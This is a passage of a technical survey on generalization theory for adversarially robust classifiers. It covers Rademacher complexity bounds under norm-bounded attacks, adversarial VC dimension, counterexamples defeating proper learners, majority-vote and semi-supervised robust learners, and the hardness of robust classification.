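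## 2018 to 2026: Rademacher complexity bounds for any data distribution

The results so far hold for particular distributions. Cullina and colleagues had shown that, for any distribution, an attack does not raise the VC dimension of half-spaces. Yin and colleagues pointed out that this does not explain why robust generalization seems so hard in practice, and used Rademacher complexity instead. Rademacher bounds are often tighter than VC bounds, and usually depend on the size of the weights and inputs rather than the number of parameters.

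### Fitting random signs

Take a sample $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and a class $F$ of real-valued functions. Toss a fair coin for each example to get a sign $\sigma_i = \pm1$, and find the function in the class that matches these signs best. The Rademacher complexity is the average quality of the match:

$$\mathfrak R(F) = \mathbb E_\sigma\left[\sup_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i)\right].$$

The Rademacher complexity is zero for a class with a single function, because the random signs average out, and one for a class of $\pm1$-valued functions that can produce every pattern on the sample.

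For a case in between, let $f(x) = wx$ with $|w|\le1$, and let the sample be 1 and 2. The best match is $\tfrac12|\sigma_1 + 2\sigma_2|$, which is 1.5 when the signs agree and 0.5 when they differ, so the complexity is the average, 1. With more points of similar size, the terms partly cancel and the complexity falls like $1/\sqrt n$.

If the loss always lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every function in the class satisfies

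$$\text{expected loss} \le \text{training loss} + 2\,\mathfrak R(\text{losses}) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This inequality uses the Rademacher complexity of the losses, not of the functions. A convenient choice is the ramp loss, which is 1 for negative margins and falls linearly to 0 at a margin of $\gamma$. It is never smaller than the 0–1 error, so the inequality also bounds the probability of an error. Its slope is at most $1/\gamma$ in magnitude, so the complexity of the losses is at most $1/\gamma$ times that of the margins. However, a training example with a margin between 0 and $\gamma$ counts as a partial error.

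The inequality holds for any data distribution, and the complexity can be computed from the sample. The inequality also holds under attack, because the worst-case loss still lies between 0 and 1. The remaining step is to find the complexity of the worst-case losses.

### Linear classifiers under attack

By the dual-norm identity, an $\ell_\infty$ attack lowers the margin of a linear classifier to $y\,w\cdot x - \varepsilon\|w\|_1$. Suppose the weights have $\ell_p$ norm at most $W$. The complexity of the attacked margins is then

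$$\tilde{\mathfrak R} = \frac1n\,\mathbb E_\sigma\left[\sup_{\|w\|_p\le W}\Big(w\cdot\sum_i\sigma_iy_ix_i \;-\; \varepsilon\|w\|_1\sum_i\sigma_i\Big)\right].$$

Maximising the two terms separately can only increase the result. The first term gives the standard complexity $\mathfrak R$. In the second, the largest possible $\|w\|_1$ is $Wd^{1/q}$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$, and the sum of $n$ random signs has an average size of at most $\sqrt n$. Yin and colleagues proved that

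$$\max\left\{\mathfrak R,\ c\,\varepsilon W\frac{d^{1/q}}{\sqrt n}\right\} \;\le\; \tilde{\mathfrak R} \;\le\; \mathfrak R + \varepsilon W\frac{d^{1/q}}{\sqrt n}$$

for a universal constant $c$ between 0 and 1. The lower bound comes from reversing all the signs, which leaves their distribution unchanged. Averaging the expression with its reversed version removes one term or the other, and the supremum of an average is at most the average of the suprema.

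An attack does not always add complexity, even though the upper and lower bounds match up to a constant factor. In the two-point example, with both labels positive, the best match becomes $\tfrac12(3-2\varepsilon)$ when both signs are positive and $\tfrac12(3+2\varepsilon)$ when both are negative. These changes cancel in the average over signs, so the complexity stays at exactly 1 for every $\varepsilon$ up to 1.5.

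The extra term contains $\sqrt d$ for $p = 2$ but no power of $d$ for $p = 1$. This is because the attack moves the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, so limiting the $\ell_1$ norm directly limits this change. A limit of $W$ on the $\ell_2$ norm still allows the weights to spread over all $d$ coordinates, and their $\ell_1$ norm can then reach $W\sqrt d$. Choosing $p = 1$ helps only if some classifier with a small $\ell_1$ norm fits the data. If the good classifiers spread their weight evenly, $W$ has to grow by a factor of $\sqrt d$, which cancels the gain.

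### The MNIST experiments

Yin and colleagues trained linear classifiers adversarially on random subsets of 1,000 MNIST images, adding an $\ell_1$ penalty of varying strength. The gap between training and test error under attack shrank as the penalty grew. The same happened with a four-layer network trained on the full dataset. These results agree with the theory, but a smaller gap does not necessarily mean a better classifier, because a heavy enough penalty closes the gap by raising the training error to match the test error.

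In a second experiment, the researchers varied the dimension of the images. They made smaller images of 196 pixels by merging each block of four pixels into one, and larger images of 3,136 pixels by replacing each pixel of value $a$ with four pixels of value $a/2$. Both changes preserve the $\ell_2$ norm of every image. For the same $\varepsilon$, the gap grew with the dimension.

In the larger images, four copies of a pixel with weights $w_1,\dots,w_4$ contribute $\tfrac a2\sum_k w_k$ to the score, the same as one pixel of value $a$ with weight $v = \tfrac12\sum_k w_k$. Attacking the four copies lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\sum_k|w_k|$, which is at least $2\varepsilon|v|$, with equality when the weights share a sign. Training on the enlarged images with budget $\varepsilon$ is therefore equivalent to training on the originals with budget $2\varepsilon$. The experiment confirms that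 a stronger attack widens the gap. The dimension matters only because the pixel values shrank while $\varepsilon$ did not.

### The size of the extra term for CIFAR-10

For data the size of CIFAR-10, $d = 3{,}072$ and $n = 50{,}000$. With the usual $\varepsilon = 8/255$, $p = 2$ and $W = 1$, the extra term is at most

$$\frac{8}{255}\times\frac{\sqrt{3{,}072}}{\sqrt{50{,}000}} \approx 0.008.$$

The standard complexity is roughly the typical length of an input divided by $\sqrt n$. If pixel values average near one half, that length is about $\tfrac12\sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 28$, so the standard complexity is about 0.12.

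Both terms contain $\sqrt d$, so it cancels in their ratio, which is about $\varepsilon$ divided by the typical pixel value, or 6%. Subtracting the average image first shortens the inputs. If the pixels have a standard deviation of 0.25, the ratio rises to 13% but still doesn't depend on the dimension.

The factor $\sqrt d$ looks alarming only when the length of the inputs stays fixed as $d$ grows. An image with 3,072 pixels and length 1 has a typical pixel value of 0.018. An attack with $\varepsilon = 0.031$ could erase the image completely, so the extra term is unsurprisingly larger than the standard one.

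For a ramp loss with $\gamma = 1$, the bound on the generalization gap, apart from the confidence term, is twice the complexity. This is about 25 percentage points without an attack, and the attack adds at most 1.6. The bound therefore cannot explain why the gap on CIFAR-10 is tens of points wider under attack than without one. An attack can also worsen the guarantee by removing up to $\varepsilon\sqrt d \approx 1.7$ from the margin of a classifier with $W = 1$. A learner left with small margins must use a smaller $\gamma$, which increases both the 25 points and the attack's addition. This effect depends on how well the classes separate, which Rademacher complexity does not measure.

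### Attacks in other norms

Khim and Loh (2019), working independently of Yin and colleagues, proved a similar upper bound by a different method in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*. They replaced a classifier $f$ with a transformed function whose value at $(x,y)$ is the value of $f$ at the worst allowed point around $x$. If the loss falls as the margin rises, the worst-case loss of $f$ equals the ordinary loss of the transformed function, so standard learning theory applies. For linear classifiers, the transformed function has an exact formula, and the extra complexity is at most $\varepsilon M/(2\sqrt n)$, where $M$ bounds the dual norm of the weights. This term contains no power of $d$ because they bound the dual norm itself.

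Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, worked out the dimension factor for every combination of norms. For $\ell_r$ attacks and weights of $\ell_p$ norm at most $W$, the extra term is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon W}{2\sqrt n}\,\max\left(d^{\,1-\frac1r-\frac1p},\ 1\right),$$

and the adversarial complexity is at least this expression divided by $\sqrt2$. The upper bound is half that of Yin and colleagues for $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The saving comes from the sign of $\sum_i\sigma_i$. When the sum is positive, the supremum of the second term is zero, at $w = 0$, so only half of the sign patterns contribute. For the CIFAR-10 figures, the extra term falls from 0.008 to 0.004.

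| Attack | Norm that limits the weights | Dimension factor | Value for $d = 3{,}072$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\sqrt d$ | 55 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_\infty$ | $d$ | 3,072 |
| $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ | 1 | 1 |
| $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ | $\sqrt d$ | 55 |
| $\ell_1$ | any | 1 | 1 |

The factor disappears when $1/r + 1/p \ge 1$. Awasthi and colleagues recommend choosing a regulariser that meets this condition, such as the $\ell_1$ norm against $\ell_\infty$ attacks or the $\ell_2$ norm against $\ell_2$ attacks. The same $\varepsilon$ allows perturbations of different sizes in different norms, so the rows of the table are not directly comparable. The smallest $\ell_2$ ball that contains an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ has radius $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, and substituting this radius into the $\ell_2$ row restores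 the missing $\sqrt d$.

### From linear classifiers to networks

Yin and colleagues proved that the $\sqrt d$ also appears for networks of any depth. Their class limits the product of the layers' spectral norms to $r$, where the spectral norm of a matrix is the most by which it can stretch a vector. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the adversarial complexity is at least

$$c\,r\left(\frac{B}{\sqrt n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac dn}\right),$$

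where $B$ is the root-mean-square length of the inputs. They contrasted this with an upper bound for ordinary learning that depends on the dimension only logarithmically. But that bound contains $B$ too, and for images $B$ grows like $\sqrt d$. The two terms in the brackets have the same ratio as in the linear case, about 6% for CIFAR-10.

Upper bounds are harder, because the worst attack on a network has no formula. The first attempts replaced the worst-case loss with a larger loss that is easier to analyse. Khim and Loh let the adversary choose a separate perturbation for each path through the network, a step they call the tree transform. This can overstate the damage. For example, no attack can change the output of the network $\max(x,0) - \max(x,0)$, which is always zero. With a separate perturbation for each path, however, the adversary can lower $x$ in the first term and raise it in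 the second, which moves the output by $2\varepsilon$ when $x$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. Khim and Loh's complexity bound grows with the square root of the depth, and the width affects it only through the norms.

For networks with one hidden layer, Yin and colleagues used a semidefinite relaxation, a convex problem whose solution is an upper limit on what the attack can achieve. The extra term in their bound is $2\varepsilon b_1b_2/(\gamma\sqrt n)$, where $b_1$ is the sum of the absolute first-layer weights and $b_2$ is an upper limit on a norm of the second layer. Limiting the first layer's $\ell_1$ norm removes the explicit dimension factor, as it does for linear classifiers.

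Both results are valid upper bounds on the adversarial risk, but they use the inflated training loss, which may be large even when a network makes no adversarial errors on its training sample. The bounds therefore do not limit the difference between adversarial training error and adversarial test error, which is what needs explaining.

Awasthi and colleagues bounded the complexity of the true worst-case loss for networks with one hidden layer. Their bound includes a factor of about $\sqrt{d\,m}$, where $m$ is the number of hidden units. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, with CIFAR-10's input dimension and number of training examples, 1,000 hidden units and every weight norm set to 1, the bound on the complexity is about 15, which guarantees nothing because an error probability cannot exceed 1. They also gave a version in which the factor depends on how many different patterns of active and inactive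 units the attacked examples produce, and suggested this as a way to remove the dependence on dimension.

### Deep networks

The usual proofs for deep networks handle one layer at a time and assume that the earlier layers determine each layer's inputs. Under attack, the worst input depends on all the layers, so changing the last layer changes what the first layer receives. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022) overcame this problem in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* and gave the first bound on the complexity of the true worst-case loss for networks of any depth.

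They compare two networks at the same point. Suppose the first network has the higher worst-case loss and reaches it at $x'$. The second network's worst-case loss is at least its loss at $x'$, so the two worst-case losses differ by at most the difference between the ordinary losses at $x'$. If the second network has the higher worst-case loss, the same argument applies at its worst point. Networks with similar weights have similar ordinary losses at every point, so their worst-case losses are also similar. The argument does not require finding the worst points.

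The rest of the proof covers the space of weights with a finite grid and counts the grid points. A standard result, Dudley's integral, turns the count into a bound on the complexity. For depth $l$, largest width $h$, inputs of length at most $B$ and weight matrices of Frobenius norm at most $M_j$ (the square root of the sum of squared entries), the bound is of order

$$\frac{(B+\varepsilon)\,h\sqrt{l\log l}\,\prod_jM_j}{\sqrt n}$$

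for $\ell_2$ attacks. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks it gains a factor of $\sqrt d$. Xiao and colleagues also constructed a case in which the complexity is at least of order $(B+\varepsilon)\prod_jM_j/\sqrt n$, so the width and depth factors are the only ones in doubt. *Adversarial generalization of unfolding (model-based) networks* (2025) uses the same tools, covering numbers and Dudley's integral, for networks whose layers imitate the steps of an iterative algorithm.

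Xiao and colleagues then trained 88 networks of the VGG family, a standard convolutional design, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Adversarially trained networks consistently had a larger product of weight norms, relative to their margins, than ordinarily trained networks. Stronger weight decay reduced the norms and the generalization gap, but also made the networks fit their training data less well. The researchers suggest that small weights are not enough to fit the attacked examples, so training moves towards large weights that generalize poorly. This plausibly explains part of the gap, but it uses the bound only to identify which quantities matter. The bound's value exceeds $10^9$ for these networks.

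Their second explanation is weaker. One adversarially trained network had a gap of 59 points under attack and 26 points without. They attribute the difference to the factor multiplying the weight norms, which is larger in their adversarial bound than in an older bound for ordinary learning. Most of that increase comes from the width $h$, which appears because the proof counts grid points in the space of weights and would be there without an adversary. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ in their bound for $\ell_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10 lowers it by only 3%.

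### Bounds without width or depth

Two papers from 2026 remove these factors in different ways. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, bounds the difference between adversarial and standard complexity by the largest average increase in loss that an attack can cause on the sample. For a network with ReLU activations, this increase is at most $\varepsilon$ times the product of the layers' norms. The bound does not explicitly include the width, depth or size of the inputs, although this product can grow quickly with depth.

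For linear classifiers, Chu's method also gives the factor $1/\sqrt n$ and recovers the earlier results, because the attack lowers every margin by the same amount and the random signs therefore cancel across examples. In a network, the reduction varies between examples, and the bound loses this factor. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the bound then does not shrink as the learner gets more data. In the linear CIFAR-10 calculation, leaving out the factor would turn 0.008 into 1.7.

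Chu also repeated the MNIST experiments of Yin and colleagues, using convolutional networks. Making the networks wider or deeper did not make the gap grow sharply. The gap was larger for images with 196 pixels than for images with 3,136, the opposite of the earlier result for linear classifiers. Dimension alone therefore does not predict the gap, even on one dataset.

More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, consider all functions with values between $-1$ and $1$ that are $L$-Lipschitz, meaning that the outputs at any two inputs differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the inputs. Let $f^+(x)$ be the largest value of $f$ within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, and $f^-(x)$ the smallest. Both are also $L$-Lipschitz, so they belong to the same class. The worst-case squared loss of $f$ is the larger of the ordinary losses of $f^+$ and $f^-$, and taking the larger of two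 losses at most doubles the complexity. The adversarial complexity is therefore at most twice the standard one for any sample and any $\varepsilon$.

This is the simplest comparison available, and it has no dimension factor. But the class is so large that its standard complexity falls only like $n^{-1/d}$. With 3,072 pixel values, halving it would take $2^{3072}$ times as much data. An attack adds little to the complexity because the class is already too large to control without one. More and colleagues also study the subset of functions with small loss, and their results for that subset do depend on the perturbation radius.

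### Slow uniform convergence and hard learning

Up to constants, the Rademacher complexity equals the largest gap between training loss and expected loss over the whole class. A lower bound on it shows that some function in the class has a training loss far from its expected loss. It does not show that a learner will choose that function, or that no learner can do well. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their lower bounds concern the complexity and not generalization, although they add that the two are correlated in many settings.

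In the Gaussian model they do not. In the earlier 10,000-dimensional example, averaging six examples gave a classifier with an adversarial risk of 1.1%. Scaled to length one, this classifier has margins of about 265 on its training examples after the attack, while the complexity of linear classifiers of length one is about 270. With $\gamma = 265$, the guarantee is only that the risk is at most about 2, which is true of any classifier because the risk cannot exceed 1.

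The same bound guarantees a risk of 1% only with roughly 5.5 million examples under attack and 2.6 million without. The averaging classifier needs six examples under attack and one without. The bound overstates both numbers by a factor of around a million and puts their ratio at about two instead of six. Comparing two Rademacher bounds is therefore a poor way to estimate how much extra data robustness takes, even when each bound is correct.

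These bounds are also distribution-free in a weaker sense than VC bounds, which give one sample size for all distributions, with no limit on weights or inputs. The Rademacher inequality holds for every distribution, but the required sample size depends on the lengths of the inputs, the norm of the weights and the margins. For inputs with very heavy tails, such as the Cauchy distribution, the standard term does not shrink as the sample grows.

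## 2018 to 2022: robust learning of VC classes and the failure of adversarial training

The first robust version of VC theory answered the question about half-spaces that Schmidt and colleagues had left open.

### Adversarial VC dimension

Cullina and colleagues begin by replacing each classifier with a corrupted version. At an input $x$, the corrupted classifier keeps the original answer if that answer is the same throughout $U(x)$. Otherwise it outputs a third value that counts as wrong for either label, because the adversary can reach a point with the wrong answer. The standard risk of the corrupted classifier equals the adversarial risk of the original, so the usual VC proofs apply to the corrupted class.

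The adversarial VC dimension is the size of the largest set of labelled examples on which the corrupted classifiers produce every pattern of right and wrong answers. Without an adversary, it equals the ordinary VC dimension. If its value is $a$, RERM comes within $\eta$ of the best adversarial risk in the class, with probability at least $1-\delta$, once

$$n \ge C\,\frac{a\log(a/\eta) + \log(1/\delta)}{\eta^2}$$

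for a universal constant $C$.

The half-space theorem requires that the adversary can move each input $x$ to any point $x+z$ with $z$ in a set $B$, which is the same for every input and is closed, convex and symmetric about zero, such as any $\ell_p$ ball with $p \ge 1$. If $B$ is bounded, the adversarial VC dimension of half-spaces in $d$ dimensions is $d+1$, the same as without an adversary. If the adversary can move inputs any distance along $k$ independent directions, the dimension falls to $d+1-k$, because a robust half-space cannot depend on those directions.

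To prove the result for bounded $B$, we scale the weights $w$ so that the strongest perturbation lowers the margin by exactly one. A half-space with offset $b$ then makes an adversarial error on $(x_i,y_i)$ when $m_i = y_i(w\cdot x_i - b)$ is at most one. The vector $(m_1,\dots,m_n)$ depends linearly on the $d+1$ numbers in $w$ and $b$. If $n > d+1$, some non-zero vector $u$ is therefore orthogonal to every such vector, and we can choose the sign of $u$ so that the sum of its entries is non-negative.

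No half-space can be right on exactly the examples with $u_i > 0$. If one were, every term $u_i(m_i-1)$ would be at least zero and some would be positive, so their sum would be positive. But the sum equals $-\sum_i u_i$, which is at most zero. The attack changes the threshold for $m_i$ from zero to one without giving the half-space any more freedom.

RERM can therefore learn half-spaces to a fixed accuracy with order $d$ examples, up to a logarithm, for every distribution.

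Other classes can behave very differently. Take the points of the plane with whole-number coordinates, and let each classifier label one point $+1$ and all others $-1$. The VC dimension is 1, because no classifier labels two points $+1$. Now let the adversary change each coordinate by at most one. The adversary can make a classifier err on a negative example when the classifier's positive point lies in the three-by-three square around the example.

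With negative examples at $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, a positive point at $(0,0)$ lies in both of the squares centred on them, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ each lie in a different one, and $(1,1)$ lies in neither. All four error patterns occur, so the adversarial VC dimension is at least 2. The same construction in $d$ dimensions gives at least $d$, while the ordinary VC dimension stays at 1.

A finite adversarial VC dimension guarantees that RERM works. The theorem leaves open whether RERM fails when the dimension is infinite, and whether another learner could succeed in that case.

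### A class that defeats every proper learner

In 2019 Montasser and colleagues found a class of VC dimension 1 on which RERM and every other proper learner fail. A small version has three inputs, all labelled $+1$, whose perturbation sets do not overlap. The class contains three classifiers, each of which outputs $+1$ everywhere except at one point. These three points lie in the perturbation sets of different inputs.

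Suppose only two of the inputs ever occur, each with probability one half. The classifier whose flaw lies near the third input has zero adversarial risk. After one example, the learner has seen one input but cannot determine which of the other two also occurs. It has to pick a classifier with a flaw near one of those two. Half the time it picks wrongly and has an adversarial risk of one half, so its average risk is at least one quarter.

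The general version has $3m$ inputs and a classifier for every choice of $m$ of them. Each classifier has a flaw near each of its chosen inputs, and no two classifiers share a flaw. The distribution is uniform on $2m$ of the inputs, and the learner sees $m$ examples. The average adversarial risk is again at least one quarter. For every proper learner, there is a distribution on which its adversarial risk exceeds $1/8$ with probability at least $1/7$, even though some classifier in the class has zero adversarial risk.

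The VC dimension is still 1, because two flaws of the same classifier always receive the same label and no classifier assigns $-1$ to flaws of two different classifiers. To extend the failure to all sample sizes at once, Montasser and colleagues combined infinitely many such classes, one for each $m$, without raising the VC dimension.

RERM finds a classifier with zero adversarial training error, so the failure is not due to weak attacks or poor optimisation. It fails because many classifiers have zero adversarial training error and the sample does not distinguish the right one from the others. Ordinary learning needs no data here, since every classifier in the general version has zero standard risk on the $3m$ inputs.

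A majority vote of any three classifiers solves the problem. No two of them are wrong at the same point, so at least two of the three are right at every point, and the vote is always $+1$. A proper learner cannot output this constant classifier because it does not belong to the class.

The example is artificial because its classifiers fail only at isolated points. Montasser and colleagues left open whether proper and improper learners differ in this way for any class of neural networks that people use.

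### Learning by majority vote

The positive result in the same paper uses voting and holds for any class of finite VC dimension $v$ and any perturbation sets. Suppose first that some classifier in the class is perfectly robust. The learner then works as follows.

1. Run RERM on every subset of the training sample of a certain size, proportional to $v$. This gives a finite pool of classifiers.
2. Replace the sample with all allowed perturbations of its examples, each with its original label. There may be infinitely many, but two points with the same label are interchangeable if every classifier in the pool treats them alike, so one point from each such group is enough.
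3. Give these points equal weight and find a classifier in the pool whose weighted error is below one third. Raise the weight of the points it got wrong, and repeat. This is boosting. After enough rounds, at least five ninths of the chosen classifiers are right at every point.
4. Keep a small selection of the chosen classifiers whose majority is still right at every point.

Step 3 always finds a suitable classifier. By ordinary VC theory, for any weighting there is a set of order $v$ points such that every classifier in the class that is correct on the set has a weighted error below one third. These points are perturbations of order $v$ training examples, and RERM on those examples gives a classifier that is correct at all of their perturbations, including those in the set. Each classifier only has to be correct at most of the individual points, because the vote corrects the remaining errors.

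The final vote depends on only $k$ training examples, those in the subsets that produced the remaining classifiers. This is a form of sample compression. The other $n-k$ examples serve as a test set, and there are at most $n^k$ ways to choose the $k$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the adversarial risk is therefore at most

$$\frac{k\ln n + \ln(1/\delta)}{n-k}.$$

For $k = 100$, $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this bound is 9.3%. The argument relies on counting this learner's possible outputs, so it does not need uniform convergence over the class.

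Here $k$ is of order $v\,v^*$, where the dual VC dimension $v^*$ is the largest number of classifiers in the class that can give every combination of answers as the input varies. The sample size is of order $v\,v^*/\eta$, up to logarithms. In general $v^*$ is only known to be below $2^{v+1}$, and for some classes it is exponential in $v$. For half-spaces $v$ and $v^*$ are both of order $d$, so the sample-size bound is of order $d^2$, worse than the guarantee for RERM.

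When no classifier is perfectly robust, the learner first discards the fewest examples needed for some classifier to make no adversarial errors on the rest. The sample size then grows like $1/\eta^2$.

The method is impractical because it calls RERM on the order of $n^v$ times. Montasser and colleagues suggested trying bagging and other ensembles, and asked whether the exponential dependence on $v$ could be reduced to linear.

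### Fewer perturbations or some tolerance

Limiting the adversary to $k$ perturbations of each input avoids the exponential. For this case, *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning* (Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, 2018) gave a bound of order $v\,k\log k/\eta^2$, apart from the confidence term. The bound also holds for RERM. The compression argument replaces $k\log k$ with roughly $\log k$, but only for the improper learner. A factor of $\log k$ is sometimes unavoidable for proper learners.

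A digital image has a finite number $k$ of possible perturbations. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values, so $k$ has about 3,780 digits and a bound proportional to $k$ is useless. The natural logarithm of $k$ is about 8,700, so a bound proportional to $\ln k$ would still include a large factor, but one could imagine collecting that much data.

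In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022) instead relaxed the target. The adversary has radius $r$, but the learner only has to match the best adversarial risk at the slightly larger radius $(1+\gamma)r$. They argue that the exact radius is usually somewhat arbitrary.

Their first learner perturbs the training inputs at random, fits an ordinary classifier, and answers each test input with the majority label among nearby points. This removes isolated flaws like those in the 2019 counterexample. If some classifier is perfectly robust at the larger radius, the method needs on the order of $v(1+1/\gamma)^{O(d)}/\eta$ examples in $d$-dimensional space. The bound is linear in $v$ but exponential in $d$, so it is not useful for images. A second learner, based on compression, needs about $v\,d\log(1+1/\gamma)/\eta^2$ examples and does not assume that a perfectly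 robust classifier exists.

Tolerance also helps methods closer to adversarial training. According to Ashtiani and colleagues, Bhattacharjee and co-authors later showed that a simple modification of RERM succeeds for a family of "regular" classes, with a sample size polynomial in both dimensions.

### Knowing the perturbation sets

RERM and the boosting learner use only the perturbation sets of the training examples. *Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2022) calls such methods local and includes adversarial training among them. It proves that for a certain class, every local learner fails on some perturbation map, even though a learner that knows the whole map needs no examples.

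The inputs in the construction form columns of three points. Every classifier in the class labels the top point $+1$ and the bottom point $-1$, but the class contains every labeling of the middle points. In each column, a coin toss decides whether the adversary can reach the middle point from the top or from the bottom, and the middle point should have the same label as that end. A learner that knows the outcome for every column can label the middle points correctly, but a local learner has to guess for every column missing from its sample. With $m$ examples and $3m$ columns, the local learner's expected adversarial risk is at least one sixth.

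This result is weak evidence against adversarial training in practice. Norm balls have the same known shape at every point, so the learner has no hidden map to guess. The class in the result also has infinite VC dimension. This is unavoidable, because the 2019 learner is local and works for every class of finite VC dimension.

The same paper gives a nearly optimal learner for any class and any perturbation map. The learner uses a graph in which each vertex is a set of $n$ labelled examples that some classifier in the class labels robustly. An edge joins two sets that share $n-1$ examples if their remaining examples have opposite labels and a perturbation $z$ in common. The shared examples and $z$ do not determine which set is the true one, so whichever label the learner predicts for $z$ is correct for only one end of the edge.

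Choosing a direction for every edge therefore defines a learner. Each vertex has a count, which is the number of examples for which some edge points away from it. The learner's expected adversarial risk after $n-1$ examples is at most the largest count divided by $n$. The best choice of directions gives a learner whose worst-case risk with $2n-1$ examples is at most four times that of any other learner with $n$. The construction extends the one-inclusion graph, a standard tool of ordinary learning theory.

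Montasser and colleagues used this graph to define a dimension $\Delta$, the largest $n$ for which some finite part of the graph forces at least $n/3$ such errors at some vertex. A class is robustly learnable exactly when $\Delta$ is finite, and in the realizable case learning takes on the order of $\Delta/\eta$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. The VC dimension does not determine robust learnability. If the adversary can turn any input into any other, only the two constant classifiers can be robust, so one example is enough to learn even the class of all classifiers, whose VC dimension can be infinite.

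They conjectured that $\Delta$ is never more than a constant times the VC dimension, which the linear bounds of 2026 confirmed.

### Unlabelled data without a Gaussian model

The column construction also shows how unlabelled data can help. Suppose the adversary can move an input one step up or down within its column, and only one end of each of $N$ columns ever occurs. To label a middle point correctly, the learner has to know which end of its column occurs. That takes order $N$ examples, which can all be unlabelled because all the classifiers agree on the labels of the ends.

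Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022), in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, proved a general version of this. The number of labels needed depends on $\mathrm{VC}_U$, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way while keeping the label constant across each input's perturbation set. $\mathrm{VC}_U$ is never larger than the VC dimension and can be far smaller. In the column example it is zero, because no perturbation set can be entirely $+1$ under one classifier and entirely $-1$ under another.

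Their learner first treats each classifier as undefined wherever its answer changes within the perturbation set, much as Cullina and colleagues did. It learns this reduced class from on the order of $\mathrm{VC}_U/\eta$ labelled examples, up to logarithmic factors, which gives a classifier with low standard risk. This classifier labels the unlabelled inputs, and a robust supervised learner then trains on these newly labelled inputs. The unlabelled sample is about as large as the labelled sample that supervised robust learning would need.

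This is close to the self-training that Carmon and colleagues analysed in the Gaussian model, but it does not achieve the same reduction in labels for half-spaces. If inputs can lie arbitrarily far apart, half-spaces can separate $d+1$ whole balls in every possible way, so $\mathrm{VC}_U$ is $d+1$. The guarantee then requires order $d$ labels, while one label can be enough in the Gaussian model.

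The reduction in labels is also smaller when no classifier is perfectly robust. With the reduced number of labels, the learner reaches three times the best adversarial risk, plus $\eta$. Attias and colleagues proved that for some classes, order $\mathrm{VC}_U$ labels cannot bring the factor below $3/2$, even with unlimited unlabelled data. Matching the best risk can take many more labels. According to *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025), also allowing tolerance makes the algorithm simpler but adds a factor of $\log v$ to the number of labels.

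Proper learners can still fail when given unlabelled data. The 2019 counterexample applies here too, because a learner cannot tell from a finite unlabelled sample which of the unseen inputs occur.

### When the true function can change within the perturbation set

The theorems above all use the constant-in-the-ball definition. In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) mostly studied the exact-in-the-ball definition, which compares the classifier with the true function at the perturbed point.

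Suppose the inputs have three bits, the data contain only 000 and 111, and the adversary can flip one bit. The true function is either the first bit or the majority of the three. Both give the same labels on the data. The table shows the adversarial risk of each classifier when the true function is the first bit.

| Classifier | Constant-in-the-ball | Exact-in-the-ball |
|---|---|---|
| First bit | 100% | 0% |
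| Majority | 0% | 100% |

Under the constant-in-the-ball definition, the majority rule is perfect whichever function is true, so the learner needs no data. Under the exact-in-the-ball definition, the learner fails for the same reason as in the earlier two-bit example. The functions disagree at 100 and 011, each one bit flip from an input in the data, and the learner cannot tell from any sample which function is true.

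Now suppose that all eight inputs are equally likely. The two functions disagree on a quarter of them, so 20 examples distinguish the functions with probability 99.7%. The learner then knows the true function and has zero exact-in-the-ball risk. The constant-in-the-ball problem, however, becomes much harder, because inputs with different labels now lie one flip apart. The lowest adversarial risk any classifier can achieve is 50%, and a constant classifier achieves it.

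Gourdeau's impossibility theorem for the exact-in-the-ball definition applies to sample sizes polynomial in the number of bits. It exempts only trivial classes, which contain at most two functions that differ at every input. For any other class, the proof uses two functions and a distribution under which they probably agree on the sample but often disagree somewhere within one bit flip of an input. The VC theorems do not contradict this result because they use the constant-in-the-ball definition and require the learner only to match the best classifier in the class.

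That requirement can be impossible to meet. A parity function outputs whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd, so flipping any one of those bits changes its output. Every non-constant parity function therefore has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 100%, even when it is the true function. Gourdeau and colleagues preferred the exact-in-the-ball definition for this reason, although measuring that risk requires knowing the true function's values at points outside the data.

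Assumptions about the distribution make learning possible again, but only against a weak enough adversary. Gourdeau and colleagues studied monotone conjunctions, which output "yes" when every bit in a chosen set is 1. If the input is 80 random bits and two conjunctions use 40 bits each, with none in common, each outputs "yes" on about one input in a trillion. A million examples will therefore almost certainly all be labelled "no" under either conjunction.

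An adversary who can flip 20 bits can make either conjunction true on more than half of all inputs, usually without making the other true. The sample does not show which conjunction is correct, so for at least one of them, the learner's expected adversarial risk is about 25% or more.

Under the uniform distribution, no learner with a polynomial sample size can robustly learn conjunctions once the number of bits the adversary can flip grows faster than the logarithm of the total number of bits. If it grows no faster than that, robust learning is possible for every log-Lipschitz distribution, where flipping one bit changes an input's probability by at most a constant factor. This works because the learner can identify short conjunctions exactly, and the adversary can rarely make long ones true.

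## 2020 to 2026: exact error curves in high dimension and their reach beyond Gaussian data

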